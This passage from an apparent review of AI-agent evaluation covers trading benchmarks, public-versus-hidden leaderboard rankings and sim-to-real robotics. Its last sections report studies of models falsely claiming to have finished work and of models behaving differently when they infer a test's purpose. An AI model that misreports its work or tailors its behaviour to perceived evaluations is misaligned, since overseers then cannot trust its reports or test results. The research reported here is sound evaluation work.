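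### Skill or exposure to the market

An agent's return also depends on how much of its money is in shares. A simple model separates the two:

agent's return − cash return = α + β · (market return − cash return) + noise.

Beta (β) measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market, and alpha (α) is the average return that this movement doesn't explain. An agent with half its money in an index fund and half in cash has a beta of 0.5. It will trail the market when prices rise and beat it when they fall, without any skill, so a leaderboard from one regime may mostly rank agents by beta.

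Wang tested six models on 56 large US stocks in three periods. The table shows average returns for four of the models with company names and dates hidden. The two Claude models had one run per period, and the others had four or six.

| Strategy | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
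| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best result of all six models in 2022 and the second worst in 2026. Its beta in 2022 was 0.01, so it avoided that year's market fall by having almost no exposure to the market. The agents reacted late in 2020. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

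After adjusting for the market and three investment styles, Wang found no significant alpha in any of 91 runs. This is weak evidence about each run, because the standard error was about 7 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of around 14 points would have been significant. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. At −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, it makes a useful skill shared by these agents unlikely. Rankings are also unreliable within one period, since runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

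Li and colleagues tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on stocks chosen from the S&P 500's past members, including companies that later left the exchange. In bear markets, the average Sharpe ratio was −0.97 for FinMem and −0.38 for FinAgent, compared with −0.28 for holding the stocks. They conclude that such agents take too much risk when prices fall. By contrast, all six of Wang's models lost less than the market in 2022.

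The agents and the bear markets both differ between studies. FinMem and FinAgent trade one stock at a time, while Wang's agents manage a whole portfolio. If 2022 counts as sideways, 2008 is the only bear year in the two decades that Li and colleagues cover. Each conclusion about how agents behave in a long decline is therefore based on only one decline.

### Fifty days of live trading

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models on live prices and news for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models divided imaginary money among 15 US stocks and cash, and separately among bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events such as elections or interest-rate decisions. The test ignores fees and assumes that the agents' trades do not move prices.

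All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. On Polymarket, 17 of them lost money, and returns ranged from −57.6% to +20.5%. GPT-4.1 had the highest stock return but lost 33.7% on Polymarket. Across the models, the correlation between Sharpe ratios in the two markets was close to zero.

Yu and colleagues conclude that success in one market does not carry over to the other. The result is consistent with that, but it would also appear if the stock rankings were mostly noise. The models' Sharpe ratios on stocks ranged from 0.60 to 2.64, and with 50 days of data, each has a standard error of about 2.2. The models held many of the same stocks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than those errors suggest, but the test is still too short to rank them. The short test also weakens the finding that stock returns had almost no correlation (0.05) with the models'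 ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

To check whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each portfolio had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2 percentage points. On stocks, a two-day delay raised them by only 0.03 points. The test gives some evidence that the agents used fresh information on Polymarket, though most still lost money there. It gives hardly any evidence that they did so on stocks.

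### Many days, few regimes

A longer trading record helps less than its number of days suggests. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data before its result is two standard errors above zero. That calculation assumes the strategy works equally well throughout. If its returns depend on the market regime, the number of regimes in the record also matters.

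Suppose a strategy's average annual return varies between regimes with a standard deviation of τ, and that luck adds a yearly variation of σ. With K regimes lasting n years each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(τ²/K + σ²/(K·n)).

If τ is 15 percentage points and σ is 16, then 15 years split into 15 regimes give a standard error of 5.7 points, but the same 15 years split into three regimes give 9.6. Unlimited data from those three regimes would not bring the error below 8.7 points, because only more regimes can shrink the first term.

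A test can get larger without covering more market regimes. Adding stocks helps little, because most of them fall together in a crash. Repeating a run shows how much the agent's randomness matters, but every run faces the same market. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money and together called the language model 7.5 million times, but all within one 21-day period.

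Tests that deliberately include several regimes usually have one example of each. *EvolveTrade* (2026) tests a system that revises its trading rules as it goes, using GPT-5-mini, on three months of 2025: a sideways month, a month of decline and recovery, and a rising September. A good result in September could come from the rise or from anything else particular to that month. *LiveMACE* (2026) runs agents in live stock and cryptocurrency markets with accounts they can't reset, so early losses stay with them. This makes the test more realistic, but it can still only cover a new regime once the market enters one.

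Language models make the shortage worse, because the cleanest test data begins after the training cutoff. GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff is February 2026, which left about nine months of clean data in Wang's test, all from a rising market. Llama 3.2 3B has almost three years of clean data because its cutoff is December 2023, but it is small and outdated. By the time a current model's clean data includes a crash and a long fall, its developer will probably have replaced it. Researchers can train models using only text from before a chosen date, which would allow clean tests in older regimes, but the results might not apply to the models people use to trade.

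## Whether scores predict hidden tests and deployment

Inflated scores can still help someone choose between two agents, as long as the better agent scores higher. But earlier examples show that a ranking from one setting may not hold in another. FastWAM dropped from second of 17 robot policies to a tie for tenth when the scenes changed, and the order of two driving planners depended on which program drove the other cars.

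### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. Rank n agents in both settings and let d be the difference between an agent's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. Suppose five agents take a public test and two hidden tests:

| Agent | Public test | Hidden test 1 | Hidden test 2 |
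|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1st) | 58 (2nd) | 70 (4th) |
| B | 85 (2nd) | 60 (1st) | 75 (3rd) |
| C | 80 (3rd) | 50 (3rd) | 90 (1st) |
| D | 70 (4th) | 40 (4th) | 65 (5th) |
| E | 60 (5th) | 27 (5th) | 85 (2nd) |
| Average | 77 | 47 | 77 |

On hidden test 1, only A and B swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. The public ranking closely matches the hidden one even though the average score falls by 30 points. On hidden test 2, the average doesn't change, but Σd² = 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 24 and ρ = −0.2, so a generalization gap of zero doesn't mean that the ranking stays the same.

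The correlation also depends on which agents the comparison includes. For the seven learned driving agents in Fail2Drive, the rank correlation between scores on ordinary and changed routes is 0.82, mostly because the three weakest agents stay at the bottom. It is exactly 0 among the top four, which are the agents most buyers would choose from.

### A competition with a hidden phase

AssetOpsBench is a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing a fault in a chiller. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams improved agents for this benchmark. Every agent used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. Teams could change how the agent made its plan in the planning track and how it carried the plan out in the execution track, but not both in the same track.

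In the public phase, agents attempted 11 scenarios from the benchmark's public collection of 141. Teams saw their scores and could submit again, with a limit of 50 attempts. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden scenarios, which involved kinds of equipment that the public scenarios did not cover.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
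| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Number of different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Only about 24 of the competition's 149 registered teams ever scored above zero, so the correlations are based on far fewer than 149 teams.

The two tracks resemble the two hidden tests in the five-agent example. Planning scores fell by 11.3 points on average, but the teams' ranking partly held. Execution scores hardly changed on average, but the ranking did not hold, as the leading team dropped from 72.73 to 45.45 while two others rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

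### What 13 teams can show

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. Thirteen teams are too few to support that. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation takes three steps:

1. Convert ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). For −0.13, z is also about −0.13.
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), which is 0.62 for 13 teams.
3. Convert both ends back into correlations.

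For execution, the interval is −0.64 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with moderate agreement, no relationship, or a fairly strong reversal. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, reports the same interval from a different method and calls the execution result only suggestive. For planning, the interval is about 0.36 to 0.87, which is good evidence of some agreement.

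These intervals describe only the measured scores. The individual scores above are all multiples of one-eleventh, so they appear to count scenarios solved out of 11. On that count, the leading team fell from 8 to 5. For a team that can solve 55% of such scenarios, a score on 11 of them has a standard error of up to 15 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 21 points, so a fall of 27 points is not unusual, especially for a team chosen because its public score was the highest.

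Noise like this makes two rankings look less related than they are. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, explains the problem for changes to AI products at Spotify. Developers there can test a change offline, on a fixed set of sample requests, or online, by giving it to some of the real users and comparing them with the rest. In his worked example, the offline result seems to explain 24% of the variation in the online result, but the true figure is 60%. If the errors in the two measurements are independent,

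measured R² = true R² × q₁ × q₂,

where R² is the squared correlation and q₁ and q₂ are the shares of each measurement's variation that are real. In the example, q₁ × q₂ must be 0.4, which would happen if noise made up about 37% of the variation in each measurement.

The noise in AssetOpsBench could be larger. If half the variation in each phase's scores were noise, the expected correlation between phases would be only about 0.5, even if the teams' true abilities ranked identically in both. If the teams hardly differed in ability, the correlation would be close to zero whatever the hidden scenarios contained. Running the same entries on another 11 of the public scenarios would provide a baseline. If the correlation were low there too, the small number of scenarios would be a more likely cause than the unfamiliar equipment.

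The official ranking also depended on how the organizers combined the scores. Within each track, the public score had a weight of 0.6 and the hidden score 0.3, so the final result depended mostly on scenarios that teams could practise on. The remaining 0.1 went to a measure of how well an answer's meaning matched the reference. By mistake, this measure ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. Correcting the scale would have swapped the first and second teams. The official winner came first in only 44% of 80 combinations of scale and track weights.

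### Ranking agents by predictive validity

In the later paper, Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards should reward predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between agents' ranks in the test sample and their ranks outside it. They suggest three ways to measure it.

| Criterion | Procedure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | Split one benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of categories in both parts | Rank on some chiller tasks, test on others |
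| Transfer between subsets | Rank on all subsets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each | Rank on chillers and compressors, test on hydraulic pumps |
| Altered wording | Change the request but not the task | Rename "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06" or add irrelevant details |

The first criterion is the least demanding, and Patel and colleagues consider a pass on it uninformative. But it provides a baseline that the competition lacked. If agents rank differently on two random halves of a benchmark, a low correlation with their ranking on hydraulic pumps is only weak evidence that the switch to pumps caused the difference.

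The third criterion works only if the altered request means the same thing as the original. One of the paper's examples replaces "last week" with "two weeks ago to one week ago". The replacement is roughly right if "last week" means the previous calendar week, but wrong if it means the past seven days, in which case the agent would need different data.

A correlation across many agents describes the benchmark and cannot rank a single agent. The paper therefore adds a score for each agent c:

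PV(c) = α · (average score) − β · (variation in rank) − γ · (spread of scores across scenarios).

The variation in rank is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the three criteria, and the spread is the difference between the upper and lower quartiles of its scores. The weights α, β and γ are still undecided.

When each scenario is simply passed or failed, the last term could penalize a middling agent more than a poor one. An agent that passes 80% of scenarios has both quartiles at 1, so its spread is 0. One that passes 60% has quartiles of 0 and 1, for a spread of 1, and one that passes only 20% has a spread of 0 again. Patel and colleagues also plan to choose the weights so that the score predicts ranks under the second and third criteria. To show that the score predicts anything new, they would need to test it on further tasks that they hadn't used to choose the weights.

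They name four conditions that should hold if their position is right, and commit to publishing it as refuted if a controlled experiment shows otherwise:

- The rank correlation between the original test and the outside test is below 0.85 on at least two of the three criteria.
- In at least 10% of random splits, one of the top three agents falls out of the top five.
- Agents with higher average scores also tend to vary more outside the original test, with a correlation above 0.2.
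- The top ten by the new score and the top ten by average score overlap by less than 0.85. (The overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.)

Some of these conditions are too easy to meet. If the two top-ten lists share nine agents, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing a single agent satisfies the fourth condition. Noise alone can satisfy the first two if the tests are small. The paper counts the competition's correlation of −0.13 as partial support for the first condition, and the upper end of its interval is below 0.85. But with 11 scenarios per phase, noise might have made the measured correlation that low.

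Patel and colleagues ran no new experiments. Besides the competition, they cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. These correlations show how much a ranking depends on the benchmark. But benchmarks test different skills, so a low correlation between two of them does not necessarily mean that agents have overfitted to either one.

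### How a hidden test wears out

The AssetOpsBench organizers ran the hidden scenarios after teams had finished their entries, so no team could tune its agent to the results. Many other leaderboards score every new submission on the same hidden tasks and report the score, which gives the developer some information about those tasks even if the tasks themselves stay private.

Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits an agent that answers by an arbitrary fixed rule, such as one based on the letters in the question. The agent will score about 50%. The developer keeps the rule if the score is above 50% and reverses it if the score is below. After doing this with 100 unrelated rules, the developer builds an agent that answers by a majority vote among them. Each rule now beats chance on the hidden test by about 4 percentage points on average, and the vote combines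 these small advantages. The final agent will score about 79% on the hidden test and about 50% on new questions.

Combining the feedback inflates the hidden score much more than picking the best of 100 equal agents, which would give only about 62.5%, as calculated earlier. Few developers would combine feedback this way deliberately, but they do a milder version of it if they keep every change that raises the hidden score and drop every change that lowers it.

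Repeated testing can inflate scores more when the feedback reveals more information. Gallego's bound, introduced earlier for program search, gives a worst case for a test of 100 randomly drawn tasks. With no feedback, the measured score exceeds the true one by at most 14 percentage points, with 95% confidence. After 50 pass-or-fail verdicts, the limit rises to 44 points. After 50 exact scores, each revealing up to about 6.7 bits of information, it exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Organizers can keep a test reliable for longer by allowing fewer submissions, reporting less detail, using more tasks or replacing the tasks periodically.

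*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot policies, gives hidden tests a smaller role. Its main ranking uses public layouts of objects that anyone can inspect and practise on. Before a result enters the verified leaderboard, the organizers also run the policy on hidden layouts to check that it performs consistently. If developers learn only whether they passed, each submission reveals little about the hidden layouts. But a policy could still gain a few places by overfitting to the public layouts and pass the check.

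### The same robots in simulation and on hardware

A hidden test usually runs in the same simulator as the public one. Robot researchers also need to know whether rankings from simulation hold on real hardware. In 2024, one group built SimplerEnv (SIMPLER) to study simulated scenes whose scores correlate with real-world performance.

The most direct test runs identical policies on the same task in the simulator and on real hardware. The MANIGUARD experiment described at the start did this with three policies. π0.5 had the most safe successes, π0 the second most and GR00T N1.6 the fewest, both in the simulator and on the real arm, in familiar and changed scenes alike. The rank correlation between simulator and hardware is 1 for both kinds of scene, but with only three policies, two unrelated rankings would be identical by chance one time in six.

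The perfect correlation also hides differences that matter to a buyer. In the familiar scene, π0.5 and π0 nearly tied in the simulator but were six successes apart on the real arm. The simulator ranked GR00T N1.6 last but didn't show that it would almost never work safely on the real arm.

RoboDojo provides a much larger collection of 30 policies prepared for a common test system, which would allow a far more precise estimate. If the correlation between simulated and real rankings were 0.8, the 95% interval would be about 0.62 to 0.90 with 30 policies, compared with 0.34 to 0.95 with ten.

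| | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 42 | 18 |
| Robots | One two-armed model | Three two-armed models, six tasks each |
| Attempts per task | 50 | 10 |
| Training recordings | 3,500 | 1,800 |
| Judging | Task success and partial progress | Average of three human evaluators' scores |

The hardware tests are unusually well controlled. The team fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lights. Before each attempt, an operator returns the objects to a recorded layout by matching the live camera image to a reference picture. Evaluators then score recordings of the attempts double-blind. With only ten attempts per task, a 50% success rate on one task has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Over all 18 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points.

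However, Chen and colleagues deliberately did not match the simulated tasks to the real ones. The two sets also have separate training recordings, and two of the three real robots do not appear in the simulator. A high correlation between the rankings would suggest that some ways of building a policy work better in both settings, but a low correlation could come from different tasks, robots or training data as well as from poor simulated physics. Measuring the simulator's own accuracy requires testing unchanged policies on matched tasks, as in MANIGUARD, but with many more policies.

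### Predicting behaviour in production

Companies that run AI products can compare offline results, from tests, with online results, from real use by customers. Schultzberg's example shows how the strength of the relationship between the two affects a decision. Suppose product changes help users as often as they harm them, and one change scores one standard deviation above average offline, measured without error. If true offline and online effects follow a joint normal distribution and offline results explain 60% of the online variation, the change has about an 11% chance of harming users. If they explain only 24%, the chance is about 29%.

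These estimates need past changes with both offline and online results, and they apply only if future changes follow the same relationship between the two. Schultzberg warns that this is hard to verify and can stop being true. A test that predicted the effect of new instructions may not predict the effect of a new language model.

Outside researchers rarely have production data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a possible substitute at OpenAI. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. A language model then judged how often each model showed certain kinds of bad behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work it had not done. Sheahan and Carroll compared these rates with estimates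 from production.

Ranking the five models by each of the two rates gave an average rank correlation of 0.57 across 18 kinds of behaviour. Randomly reshuffling the models produced a correlation this high only about twice in 100,000 tries. WildChat therefore helps predict which models misbehave more in production, although the predicted order is often partly wrong.

The method did worst on the six kinds of behaviour most closely tied to agent work, where the average error was about 37 times larger than on the rest. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, a few very large errors probably account for much of that average. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they give a model little opportunity to misreport what a tool did.

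Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and compared the ranking with one from Petri, a set of artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Across 11 models, the correlation was 0.97. This is much higher than 0.57, but it measures agreement between two tests, not between a test and production. Models from several companies also probably differ more from each other than five models from one company do, which makes their order easier to reproduce, as with the weak driving agents in Fail2Drive.

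A company with access to recent production conversations can replay those instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, reports that in 8 of 11 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed, replaying conversations predicted the new rate better than the previous model's production rate did. It also predicted better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where the two could be compared. With so few cases, a method no better than the alternative would win at least 8 of 11 about 11% of the time, and all four about 6% of the time.

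### When agents do worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. An agent that had overfitted to the evaluations should show the opposite gap, doing better in them than in production.

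This result alone doesn't establish the cause. The evaluations may be harder than the production situations, which call for a similar decision but are not copies of them. The six results also aren't independent, since any flaw in the evaluations would affect every model.

Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models about the evaluation. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed its success rate substantially. The correct objective and a wrong one moved the rate in opposite directions. Added difficulty cannot explain this effect, because only the stated objective changed. The models that most often named a wrong objective in their reasoning had the largest gaps between evaluation and production. Mistaken guesses about the test may therefore explain part of the gap, although a pattern across six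 models is weak evidence on its own.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that, on a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the prompt as a test of its limits. The purpose that a model's reasoning assigns to a test can thus be associated with more or less compliance, and the test score can be above or below the compliance rate in production.

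When choosing between models, a gap that varies from model to model is worse than a large one that is the same for all, because an equal loss would not change their order. The gap is largest for models that tend to misread the objective, so a model that makes good decisions in production could rank below one that makes worse decisions but correctly guesses the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations as one of several methods, alongside monitoring during training and deployment and audits that search for failures.
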